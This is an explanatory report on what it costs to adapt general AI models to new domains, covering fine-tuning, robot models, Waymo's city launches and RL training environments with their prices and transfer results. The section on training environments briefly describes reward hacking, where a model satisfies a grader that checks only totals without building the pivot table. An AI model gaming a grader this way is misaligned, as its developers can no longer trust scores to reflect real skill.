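- **Storage.** At two bytes per weight, a fully fine-tuned copy of GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes and a LoRA correction takes up about 38 megabytes. A provider can keep one copy of the base model and switch between thousands of customers' corrections.
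- **Calculation.** Every example still has to pass through the whole model, so the amount of arithmetic falls by a third at most.

An engineer can also easily undo a mistake made with LoRA, since removing the correction restores the original model. But LoRA doesn't reduce the cost of finding or labelling examples, and a domain that differs greatly from the pretraining data may need a more complicated correction than a low rank allows.

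Even without LoRA, computing is a small expense when fine-tuning small models. In experiments by Grangier and colleagues, fine-tuning a model with 126 million parameters on a million tokens, about ten books, took little more than a minute on one graphics processor. A model six times larger took seven minutes. The researchers say some projects cannot afford to collect more than a few million tokens, so those projects would spend far more on ten books' worth of suitable text than on training.

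### Where specialised models still win

A firm choosing between a prompt and a fine-tuned model has price, accuracy and privacy to consider. Price depends mostly on volume. If a prompt contains 2,000 tokens of examples and each item to classify is 100 tokens long, a model working from the prompt reads 2,100 tokens per item, 21 times as many as a fine-tuned one. The difference in price is trivial for a few hundred items, but for a hundred million a year it could easily pay for the training. Some providers reduce the extra expense by storing the examples after the first reading. The fine-tuned model can often be smaller too, which further lowers the price of each use.

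*Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems*, a doctoral thesis at Tilburg University (Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami, 2026), reports that general language models often struggle with the terms and style of professional texts. Even after fine-tuning, they typically need a lot of domain data to come close to the accuracy of smaller systems built for translation in that domain. Small differences in accuracy matter because a wrong dose in a translated medical leaflet can hurt someone. But the studies behind these findings date from 2024, and the best models of late 2026 are several generations newer, so the findings are weaker evidence that specialised systems still have an advantage.

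The thesis also tests a combination of the two approaches, in which a small model adapted to the domain chooses the example translations for a large model's prompt. This improved the translations and used less computing than fine-tuning the large model. The large general model does the translating, but someone still has to adapt the small one.

Privacy concerns can either discourage or encourage fine-tuning. Banks, hospitals and law firms have data that could improve a model, but sending it to another company may be risky or illegal. Owners of the leading models do not release their weights, so a customer who wants to fine-tune one has to upload the data, as Qian and colleagues explain. Prompts that contain confidential documents raise the same problem. A firm that cannot send its data elsewhere can fine-tune a freely available model on its own machines, and may accept a weaker model to do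 so.

Cheaper training may not raise the profits of firms that adapt models. Qian and colleagues analyse a simplified market in which one company owns a general model and two rivals pay to fine-tune it. As computing gets cheaper, consumers and the model's owner gain, but the two rivals may earn less because both can afford to improve their products and neither gains much advantage. The result is theoretical and nobody has checked it against real firms, but it suggests that a fall in *c* can increase the use of AI while making it less profitable to adapt.

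### What became cheap and what did not

In 1985, Lenat's team had to enter into Cyc by hand the fact that half a piece of coke is still coke. A language model learns most such common knowledge from ordinary text, along with grammar, the main human languages and standard formats such as contracts, invoices and computer code. Builders used to add these again for each project. The base model now includes them, so a user who needs a French summary of an English contract can ask for it.

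Adapting models to private data has not become easier in the same way, because public text does not contain it. In *An overview of domain-specific foundation model*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe two difficulties besides secrecy. The data may be in a form that was rare in general models' training data, such as readings from an unusual sensor, or it may come from surroundings unlike any in that training data. Even if a factory shares its vibration measurements, a language model may be able to do little with them.

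Preparing private data takes experts. Qian and colleagues cite an account of CoCounsel, an AI assistant for lawyers, whose developers fine-tuned it on about 30,000 legal questions. A team of lawyers, other specialists and engineers spent six months refining the questions. The size of the team is unknown, but if ten people each earned $150,000 a year, their six months of work cost $750,000, or $25 a question. Scaling up the timings of Grangier and colleagues gives about 30 processor-hours of training, or $60 at $2 an hour, if each question and answer was 500 tokens long and a model with 70 billion parameters went through the whole set three times. On these assumptions, eliminating the computing cost would save less than 0.01% of the total. The total would fall substantially only if people had to prepare far fewer questions, or if AI agents could prepare them.

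Local rules take less work to handle, but they come up everywhere. Bloomberg's researchers give the example of a made-up headline that begins with the company's name, followed by a report that Mr. Musk has added features to Twitter. A program that marks names has to decide whether to mark "Bloomberg", which is only the source of the news, whether the person's name is "Musk" or "Mr. Musk", and whether Twitter is a company or a product. Every answer is reasonable, and the right one depends on what the customer wants to do with the results. A general model can follow such rules once they are in its prompt, which takes much less work than labelling thousands of headlines. But somebody at the company must still notice these questions, settle them and write down the answers.

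More places have their own rules than a list of professions suggests. Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami defines a domain by where a text comes from, because "medical" can cover both a hospital's clinical reports and a leaflet for the public, which differ in vocabulary and style. By that definition, two hospitals may be two domains. A good general model can treat them as one for most purposes, but each hospital will want evidence that the model works on its own reports.

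Gathering that evidence is the part of adaptation that language models have done least to make easier. GPT-4 could be scored in medicine and finance because exam boards and researchers had already prepared questions with agreed answers. Most workplaces have nothing similar. Translation companies try to save money on human checking by using programs that estimate how good a translation is, but the Tilburg thesis finds these programs especially vulnerable to a change of domain, because they learn from carefully marked examples, which are scarce. When such a program gives wrong scores, people end up checking good translations, and bad ones may get through. So although a general model can now translate a new kind of document immediately, the program that should check the translation may still need training on that kind of document.

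## Robots and driverless cars: new homes, new bodies, new cities

Most of the text that language models learn from was already online, where people had put it for their own reasons. Nobody had a similar reason to record the joint angles of a robot arm wiping a table. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) points out that even the largest collections of robot data are much smaller than those for images or text, and often cover only one setting, one set of objects or a narrow range of tasks. Robot builders have therefore usually trained a separate model for each job, each robot and even each room.

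Robots' bodies also differ, so a command that makes one arm pick up a cup may make another knock it over. Mistakes do more damage than they do in a game, because a robot can break things while it learns, whereas AlphaZero could lose millions of games of chess and use up only computing time. Physical Intelligence (2026), a company that makes general models for robots, wrote in February that anyone who wanted a robot for a real job still had to build the controllers, data pipelines and models before starting on the job itself.

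### From pictures and words to movements

Many general robot models are now *vision-language-action models*. Builders start with a model that already handles pictures and text, then train it on recordings of robots at work, many made by people steering the robots remotely. The model learns to predict the robot's next action from camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the plate".

Google's RT-2 writes movements as text. It divides the range of each kind of movement into 256 steps, so a short string of numbers can specify how far to move the gripper in three directions, how far to turn it and how far to open it. If one range runs from 10 centimetres left to 10 centimetres right, for instance, step 128 means almost no movement and step 255 means 10 centimetres right. A model that can continue text can then respond to an instruction with a movement. The robot moves, the camera takes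 another picture and the cycle repeats several times a second.

Producing movements as text is slow, so newer models often have a separate part that produces them. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes how Physical Intelligence's April 2026 model works.

1. A planning model, or a person, breaks "clean the kitchen" into steps such as "open the fridge door".
2. For some tasks, an image generator draws what the cameras should see at the end of the step.
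3. The main model combines these with the current camera views, recent frames and the positions of the robot's joints. It starts with random movements and refines them five times into a sequence of 50, which takes most of the robots one second to perform.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 movements, and the model then plans again from what the cameras now see.

The training data includes clumsy and failed attempts, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. When the model is used, the prompt specifies a quality of five out of five and no mistakes. Adding poorer recordings of laundry folding could make the model worse without the labels, but it kept improving with them, so the company could use recordings it would otherwise have had to filter out.

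### New bodies

O'Neill and colleagues pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, containing more than a million recordings of 22 kinds of robot. They trained models on data from nine kinds of arm and ran 3,600 trials to see whether data from other robots helped.

Pooling data from different robot arms helped most where data was scarce. In five settings with small datasets, the shared model succeeded about 50% more often on average than the models the laboratories had built for their own robots. Where one robot already had plenty of data, the result depended on the model's size. A 35-million-parameter model scored 92% when it learned from Google's robot alone but 73% when it learned from all the arms, a clear case of negative transfer. A 55-billion-parameter model that learned from all the arms scored 91%.

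Skills also transferred from one robot to another. The team gave Google's robot tasks that appeared only in recordings of a smaller arm, the WidowX. The large model succeeded 27.3% of the time when its robot data came only from Google's robot, and 75.8% when it came from all nine arms. Leaving out the main WidowX dataset reduced the score to 42.8%, so much of the gain came from that one source. However, every robot in these tests had appeared in the training data, so the experiments did not measure how hard it is to adapt the model to a completely new robot.

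In a harder test, Ai and colleagues had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms. They had recorded a much lighter two-armed robot folding laundry, but their limited data on the UR5e arms showed only other tasks. π0.7 still folded the shirts in 80% of attempts. The people who steered the small robot often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, while π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited the larger arms better.

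This kind of transfer can save a lot of recording. Suppose a company has ten kinds of robot and 100 tasks. If every pairing needs its own recordings, the company must make 1,000 sets. If a task learned on one robot works on all the others, 110 sets might be enough, 100 for the tasks and ten for the robots. At an 80% success rate, many pairings would still need extra work.

### New homes

Physical Intelligence had tested transfer between homes a year earlier in *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025). The company trained a model on about 400 hours of data from wheeled robots doing housework in about 100 homes, or roughly four hours per home. But 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from elsewhere, including other robots, laboratory tasks and captioned pictures from the web.

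To find out how many homes the model needed, the team trained versions on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, then tested them in mock homes that were not in the training data. The tasks were putting dishes in the sink, packing a drawer, putting laundry away and making a bed. Scores generally rose with the number of locations, even though every version trained on the same number of recorded examples. With 104 locations, the model did about as well as one trained on recordings from the test homes themselves. For these four tasks, the model needed almost no data from each new home. Thousands of homes could therefore count as one domain, just as Li and colleagues assumed that one vision system could serve many firms.

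Without the general data, both the 104-location model and the one trained on the test homes did much worse. The full model also worked in three real homes, but the scores measured the share of steps completed, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink got about 50%.

A stricter test in 2026 counted only completed tasks. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that humanoid robots made by the company Figure completed 56% of trials of tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. A version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed only 9%. Even with the recordings, the robots did not complete 44% of trials, so an owner would still have to check their work.

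Long tasks are difficult because small errors accumulate. If a task has ten steps and the robot gets each one right 95% of the time, it finishes the whole task only about 60% of the time. *X2Real* (2026) found this pattern in simulated tests of four general models. The models often made real progress on a long task without finishing it, and all four did worse when conditions differed from their training. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) based its analysis mainly on partial progress because overall success on 50 simulated household tasks was so low.

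A model's score also depends heavily on the test. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) gave four models the same number of demonstrations, 50, on two sets of simulated tasks. The models averaged 94% to 98% on one set and 36% to 50% on the other, which simulates household work. A claim that a robot can learn from 50 demonstrations therefore means little without a description of the task.

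Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, instead connected OpenAI's GPT Astra to a humanoid robot through a library of ready-made skills, such as walking to a place, picking something up and opening a drawer. The robot threw out spoiled milk and fetched medicine that was out of view in a kitchen it had never seen, without any training for that kitchen. Two demonstrations can't show how often the system would succeed, and an engineer has to build any skill the library lacks. But the planning came from a general model that OpenAI had already paid to develop.

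### New tasks from seconds of data

In a new home, a robot usually performs familiar actions in a different layout, but a new task may require actions it has never done. π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

The robot still could not do some long tasks without help. When asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts and did part of the job, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026). It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The team then trained the planning model on those instructions, and the robot could do the task alone about as well as with a coach. The expert labour consisted largely of explaining the task aloud, and nobody had to steer the robot's arms.

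The task was not entirely new, though. The company searched its data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, as well as related outside data. Ai and colleagues concede that with so much varied training data, they often cannot tell whether a task is truly unseen. They did show that variety matters, since the model did far worse on new tasks when they removed the most varied fifth of their data than when they removed a random fifth.

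Another company, Generalist, has reported the largest fall in the data needed for each task. Developers needed 1 to 20 hours of robot data to adapt π0, Physical Intelligence's first general model, released in 2024, according to Sacra's *Physical Intelligence open source flywheel*. Generalist's *GEN-1*, from April 2026, needed about one hour. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model released in August that can copy a task from one demonstration in its input, much as GPT-3 did with text.

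| Model | Data for each new task | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-1 | About 1 hour of robot data | 99% |
| GEN-1.5, after ten small updates to its weights | 5 minutes, about 50 demonstrations | 83% |
| GEN-1.5, with no change to its weights | One demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds | 59% |

GEN-1 and GEN-1.5 did different tasks. GEN-1's average comes from servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-1.5 did ten simpler, shorter tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. On GEN-1's tasks, the company's previous model averaged 64%, and a version with no pretraining averaged 19%. These results are strong evidence that a better base reduces *c*, the cost of adapting to each domain.

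Generalist concludes that after enough pretraining, "the cost of adaptation becomes negligible". That is true of the data needed to reach 59% success on a simple task, but a packing line could not use a robot that failed two times in five. The shared base model has also become very expensive. GEN-1 learned from half a million hours of recordings that people made while wearing sensors, about 280 years of full-time work at 1,800 hours a year. GEN-1.5 had been in training for more than eight months. As with GPT-4 in finance, the cost has moved from *c* to *F*, the shared base, and a robot maker needs many customers to recover it.

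Most of those customers will probably still want to adapt the model. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began offering its models through an online service that lets companies upload their data, fine-tune a model and run it on their own robots.

### What remote operation says about the hardware

Dwarkesh Patel argues that today's robots have good enough arms and grippers but lack a person's ability to learn. His evidence is that a person, with a little practice, can steer one of these robots remotely and do useful work with it. This is part of his wider case that current AI is still missing something basic about learning.

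*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this. It compared four publicly available models with people who remotely operated the same robot arm in the same set-up. The best model took about seven times as long per operation as the people did. The arm cannot explain the difference, because both used it.

Robot bodies are not especially scarce either. According to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026, but most of the growth in shipments came from theme parks, shops and public venues. If hardware were the only obstacle, more of that growth should have come from factories and homes, although price and safety rules may also have held those buyers back.

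The shirt-folding experiment complicates the argument. Ai and colleagues asked ten experienced operators to fold shirts with the heavy UR5e arms, which none of them had used for that task. π0.7 nearly matched them on this task, succeeding 80% of the time to their 80.6%, though they completed slightly more of the steps on average. But the operators averaged 375 hours of remote operation, or more than nine working weeks, and ranked in the top 2% by experience, so the result is little evidence of how quickly a new operator learns.

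The operators and the model each failed about one time in five, while most adults can fold a shirt by hand almost every time. Some of the remaining failures may come from the robot, since Physical Intelligence describes its arms as heavy and its grippers as relatively imprecise. Others may come from the controls or from the operators' lack of practice with these arms. To separate these causes, researchers could have the same people do a job by hand and by remote control, then have a model do it with the same robot. The gap between hand and remote control would measure the effect of the hardware and controls together, and any further gap between remote control and the model would measure what the model had yet to learn.

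Remote control can also make the hardware look worse than it is. Generalist notes that operators can't feel force through the controls, see the work poorly and work with a delay. GEN-1 learned from people using their own hands, then improved through practice, and it could work faster than its demonstrations. It folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier models. So the argument holds up well for picking, packing and folding, where learning has already produced large gains on existing machines. It is weaker for jobs that depend on touch or nimble fingers, because better learning can't add fingers to a robot, and all the arms in the π0.7 experiments had simple two-jaw grippers.

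### Waymo's later cities

Driverless cars have a narrower task than household robots, but their mistakes can kill people. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, started its service in Phoenix. It began driving there without anyone at the wheel in late 2017 but didn't open driverless rides to the general public until October 2020.

Waymo now enters a city in stages. It maps the streets and tests its cars with a specialist at the wheel, then removes the specialist and carries only employees. After that it invites people from a waiting list, and finally it lets anyone book a ride. The later stages have become much shorter.

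| City | Waymo announces driverless testing | First public riders | Open to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | November 2025 | 24 February 2026 | 4 August 2026 |
| San Antonio | November 2025 | 24 February 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
| San Diego and Tampa | 8 July 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 |

Waymo took nearly three years to go from driverless testing to a service open to everyone in Phoenix, almost nine months in Dallas and 14 weeks in Tampa. It had three service areas in February 2025, ten cities a year later and 14 by September 2026. These dates come from Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) and two posts in its *From the road* (2026), CleanTechnica's *Waymo Opens Up Service in Orlando, Dallas, Houston, & San Antonio* (2026) and *Waymo Hits Summer Break With Coast To Coast Expansion* (2026), and Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*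 (2026).

The table leaves out mapping and the earlier tests. InsideEVs reported in 2025 that Waymo was already preparing its Denver service, which opened to its first public riders in September 2026. The whole process there therefore took at least eight months, still far less than in Phoenix.

Waymo attributes the faster launches to a "generalizable" driving system and a standard procedure for starting operations. A more generalizable system would reduce the technical work of moving to a new city, but a standard procedure could speed up launches even if the software had not improved. The launch dates alone aren't enough to separate the two effects. The number of available cars may also matter, since a company with too few cars has a good reason to keep a waiting list.

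Some conditions still need separate work. When Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone, it had not yet begun driverless testing on the city's freeways and was still testing at one of the airports. For Denver, it planned to use a vehicle with a driving system designed with snowier roads in mind, according to Quartz (2026). A new car also counts as a new body. In July Waymo was moving its existing driving system to the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist at the wheel during the early tests. For Waymo, a domain may therefore be a type of road, a climate or a vehicle more than a city. If so, entering a twentieth city could take much less work if it resembled the first 19 than if it were the first snowy one.

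Permits are a separate obstacle, and better driving software will not necessarily speed them up. *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026) reports that Waymo received the last approval it needed for its San Diego service in August 2026, six weeks after announcing driverless testing there. The same announcement included Las Vegas, which was not among the September openings. According to Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026*, Waymo sometimes gets from mapping to paid service within months, but progress can be slower where no rules for driverless cars exist.

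Even if adapting the software to a new city cost nothing, a driverless car company would still have to pay for the fleet. In an invented example, a city needs 200 cars at $100,000 each and a $5 million depot for charging and cleaning them, for a total of $25 million before the first ride. If adapting the software costs another $10 million, eliminating that cost would reduce the total from $35 million to $25 million. The company would still have to decide whether the city had enough riders to justify the remaining expense.

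Tesla hopes to avoid much of the local work. According to CleanTechnica, it wants a system that uses general AI to drive the same way anywhere, whereas Waymo maps each city. CleanTechnica gives no figures for how well Tesla's approach works. A fair comparison would need independent counts of how often each company's cars crashed or needed help in cities new to them, and figures for what each company had spent before arriving.

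### Which costs are falling

The amount of data needed for another home, city or simple task has fallen sharply, and so has the expert labour needed to teach a robot. Vehicles, depots and permits have not become cheaper in the same way. Checking may be the hardest part of the technical work to reduce, because physical trials take time.

Arkhangelskiy notes that robot researchers usually run fewer than 25 trials per condition. If a robot succeeds 25 times out of 25, its true failure rate could be as high as 11%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Showing that it fails less than 1% of the time would take about 300 successes in a row, or five hours at one minute each, for a task the robot may have learned from a 12-second demonstration. Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 successes in a row, or 50 hours. GEN-1's run of 1,800 packed blocks easily meets the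 1% standard, but its run of 86 folded T-shirts does not.

Builders can share this cost across domains only if success in one place is good evidence of success in the next. Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026, and those miles presumably help it to judge a new city before it arrives. Yet it still checks every new city in stages, sending specialists first, then employees, then invited riders.

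## Training environments: what a new skill costs and how far it carries over

Office work has only some of the advantages of board games for training AI. Thousands of copies of a spreadsheet program can run at once, and nobody loses money when a model ruins a practice set of accounts, but there are no fixed rules for judging whether a sales report is right. AI companies now pay people to make up for this by building RL environments, which combine a simulated workplace with tasks and a grader. The prices of these environments are a recent measurement of *c*, the cost of adapting a general model to a new domain.

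### How an environment trains a model

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this business for the research institute Epoch AI, give a copy of Excel as one example of a training environment.

1. The model receives a workbook of sales records and an instruction to make a pivot table, a kind of summary, showing revenue by region.
2. It clicks on cells, opens menus and types formulas, and after each action it sees how the workbook has changed.
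3. When it finishes, a grading program compares its table with a correct one and gives a score of 1 or 0.
4. The model starts the same task afresh, say 64 times. It chooses its actions partly at random, so the attempts differ.
5. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the actions in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

A common way to decide how strongly each attempt should count in step 5 is

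*advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores*

If 16 of the 64 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, and each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is about 7.9, so training pushes the model strongly towards what it did in that attempt. If all 64 fail or all 64 succeed, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them, though the developer has still paid for all 64.

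Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at a task at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. Tasks become too easy as models improve, so the developer has to find harder ones.

The grader also needs careful work. In the spreadsheet example, a model could add up the revenue itself and type in the totals. A grader that checked only the totals would give it full marks, and training would teach the model to avoid pivot tables. Developers call this *reward hacking*. The interviewees consistently named resistance to it as their top requirement, and one said that a grader takes many rounds of checking to get right.

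### Prices

The cheapest simulated workplaces are copies of websites. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts the usual price at about $20,000 each and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. At that price, 300 would cost $6 million. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that a good copy of a complicated product such as Slack, the office messaging program, can cost around $300,000.

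Tasks cost extra, and most sell for $200 to $2,000 each, though an especially complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. Buyers pay four to five times as much for exclusive use of the material.

Much of this money pays experts such as accountants, doctors and lawyers to design the tasks, write out the expected solutions and decide what should earn marks. The interviewees apparently found it harder to manage these experts and check their work than to find them. The checks include making sure that the experts haven't handed the job to a language model.

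Coding tasks can be much cheaper because programmers often write tests for their own code, and a test can serve as a grader. Kourabi and Patel describe an automatic process that began with 450,000 changes that programmers had proposed on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It kept a change only if at least one test failed before the change and passed after it, and if the change met a few other conditions. This produced 21,336 tasks. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train one of its models. An expense report rarely comes with a test of whether someone filled it in correctly, so a person has to write one.

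Developers also pay for computing. The best-known estimate comes from Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assumed that an attempt at a task would soon use 500,000 tokens, that each task needed 64 attempts, and that a million tokens cost $15. On these assumptions, one round of training on a task costs $480, and five rounds cost $2,400.

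The estimate depends heavily on the length of an attempt. In August 2025, typical attempts used about 100,000 tokens, which would make the total only $480. The estimate also uses the price per token that xAI charged customers for Grok 4, which was presumably higher than the cost of the computing.

Erdil and colleagues concluded that spending only $100 on a task would be a false economy when the computing cost so much more, and predicted that AI companies would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Mechanize would benefit if they did. Barber and Denain's range of $200 to $2,000, from early 2026, was still below that. Companies seldom publish these prices, so it is hard to tell whether they reached the predicted level by August.

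Estimates of total spending vary even more. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions a year, and expected AI companies' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even fivefold growth from $50 million would bring Anthropic's spending to only $250 million. Wing VC invests in the field and contributed to the $40 million raised by the environment builder Bespoke Labs (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

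### From one application to ten million workplaces

Suppose a developer wants a model to learn one office application, and buys a copy of it for $20,000 and 200 tasks for $1,000 each. This environment costs $220,000. Computing costs another $2,400 per task, or $480,000, which brings the total to $700,000. The total would fall to $540,000 with the cheapest tasks, and rise to about $1.2 million with the most expensive tasks and a $300,000 copy.

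Suppose there are 10,000 applications worth learning, and workplaces use each in 1,000 different ways. For example, one company might want revenue by region before tax, another might want it after tax, and a third might define regions in its own way.

| What the model must learn | Environments | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One application | $220,000 | $480,000 | $700,000 |
| 10,000 applications | $2.2 billion | $4.8 billion | $7 billion |
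| 10 million workplace versions | $2.2 trillion | $4.8 trillion | $7 trillion |

A leading AI company could afford the $7 billion in the second row. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion in 2026 on computing for research and development, so $7 billion is a little over a third of one year's budget. The company could also spread the cost over several years and reuse the environments for later models. It could start with the 300 most popular applications, which would cost $210 million.

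Paying for the third row would take about 370 years of that OpenAI budget. That estimate is probably too high, because a workplace version would not need a new copy of the application or all 200 tasks. If ten tasks were enough, each version would cost $34,000, but ten million versions would still cost $340 billion.

The AI company would not have to pay for all of this, since each workplace could buy its own version. A bank could easily afford $34,000 for one application, but for the bakery that stood to save $14,400 a year by automating its ingredient checks, that would be more than two years' savings. Training on common software is therefore affordable, but training on local variations is affordable only for large employers. Svanberg and colleagues found the same pattern for computer vision.

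Small changes in how a task is worded can greatly affect whether an agent succeeds. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents had to schedule meetings. They succeeded about 90% of the time when the task named the exact calendar to use, but only about 40% when it described the calendar in ordinary language, though someone who had worked in the office for a week would know which calendar was meant.

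The same person could find out by asking a colleague, though, without $34,000 of training. The last row of the table assumes that a model has to practise every local version. The cost would mostly disappear if practice on some tasks prepared the model for the others. Researchers have tested how often that happens, mainly with small models.

### Training in one domain and testing in another

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Guru, a collection of problems in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation and tables. In the simulation problems, the model must predict a program's output without running it. The team started with about 685,000 problems and kept 92,000 after removing duplicates, faulty answers and problems that were too easy or apparently impossible.

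Researchers trained two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time. The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when the training problems came from another domain, but they improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless they were trained on those domains directly.

The difference is clear in this table, which compares two models trained mostly on mathematics with one trained on all of Guru, using the same tests. All three started from the same 7-billion-parameter base.

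| Test | Guru (six domains) | Open-Reasoner-Zero (mainly mathematics) | SimpleRL (mainly mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 77.3 | 80.8 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 82.6 | 67.4 | 58.1 |
| HiTab (questions about tables) | 74.2 | 54.1 | 50.4 |
| Zebra Puzzle (logic) | 39.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

In a zebra puzzle, the solver uses clues such as "the Norwegian lives next to the blue house" to work out who lives where. Training on mathematics barely helped with these puzzles.

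Cheng, Hao and colleagues suspect that pretraining explains the pattern. The base model had already read a lot of mathematics, code and science, so practice at any kind of careful reasoning could bring that knowledge out. It had seen few zebra puzzles and had to learn the skill from scratch. If they are right, private office procedures should behave more like zebra puzzles than like mathematics, because they are missing from public text. The costs in the expensive row of the table would then be harder to avoid.

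Training on harder mathematics problems made the 7-billion-parameter model better at mathematics but reduced its score on the easy coding test from 82.3 to 73.1. Training on all six domains together usually worked as well as training on the target domain alone, and sometimes better. A developer who wants a broad model does not seem to lose much by mixing domains, at least when there are only six.

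Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 publicly available models with their pre-RL versions. On average, scores rose by 2.87 percentage points in the domains the models were trained on and fell by 3.19 points in other domains. Results varied widely between models. One 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30 points at coding and lost 23 in other domains, while a 14-billion-parameter model from the same series gained about 25 points at coding and 24 in other domains.

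Different teams had trained these models in different ways, so Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiment. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 40,000 mathematics problems. Its score rose by 3.1 points in mathematics and fell by 1.8 points overall in other subjects, although its coding improved. The losses came in subjects such as law, medicine and finance, where problems have no fixed sequence of logical steps.

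When Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model from Meta, its scores rose 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere. They treat the two results as alike because, in both, the gain in mathematics was about five points more than the change in other domains. But a hospital choosing a model would care more that the first model got worse outside mathematics while Meta's improved.

The most encouraging result comes from Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. One learned by RL, with a reward for each correct answer. The other learned by *supervised fine-tuning*, imitating worked solutions from a larger model. RL raised the coding score from 29.7 to 40.6 and the graduate-level science score from 42.6 to 57.7, and slightly improved instruction-following. Supervised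 fine-tuning reduced the coding score to 21.9 and the instruction-following score from 69.2 to 42.3.

*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast when testing separate skills such as calculating, recalling facts and spotting errors. RL kept these skills in balance, while imitation strengthened a few and weakened others. Neither method helped much on tasks that involve little reasoning.

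Some of the gains that Huan and colleagues found may come from how they ran the tests. Their model scored 10.7 on a set of planning problems before training, but when another team tested the same untrained model on the same set a year later, it scored 54.3. A base model often doesn't put its answer where the grader checks, so training can raise its score by teaching it where to put the answer, even if it gets no better at planning.

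### Agents that forget how to shop

All of these tests involve answering questions, but the environments that AI companies buy require many actions in a row. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied transfer between four environments of that kind in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*: WebShop, a simulated online shop; ALFWorld, a simulated household; SciWorld, a simulated laboratory; and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid.

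The team trained a Meta model with 8 billion parameters on one environment at a time. Training on Sokoban raised its success rate at Sokoban by 36 points but cut its success rate at shopping from 34.4% to 15.0%. Training on shopping cut its success rate at household tasks from 25.8% to 10.8%. The drop in shopping may overstate the problem, because the model had only just learned to shop in a short round of training and may not have learned the skill firmly.

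A simple change recovered some of the loss. The team added irrelevant details to what the model saw, such as a remark that the wall was blue, so that it had to pick out what mattered. After this version of the Sokoban training, the model still succeeded at shopping 24.8% of the time. Showing the model examples from several environments before RL began also protected its skills in those environments, but made it more likely to lose skills in the one the team had left out.

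Training on the abstract box puzzle damaged other skills less than training on the realistic household did, so realism was not what made an environment good for transfer. Liu and colleagues think the amount of information an environment shows and the length of the plans it requires matter more, though four environments are too few to be sure. If the finding holds, a $300,000 copy of Slack may be worth buying to teach a model Slack, but a developer who wants general skill might do better spending the same money on fifteen cheaper environments.

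### The same training with opposite results

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B and Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, taken from the study by Huan and colleagues. Both models got better at mathematics, but their scores on many other tests moved in opposite directions.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
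|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |

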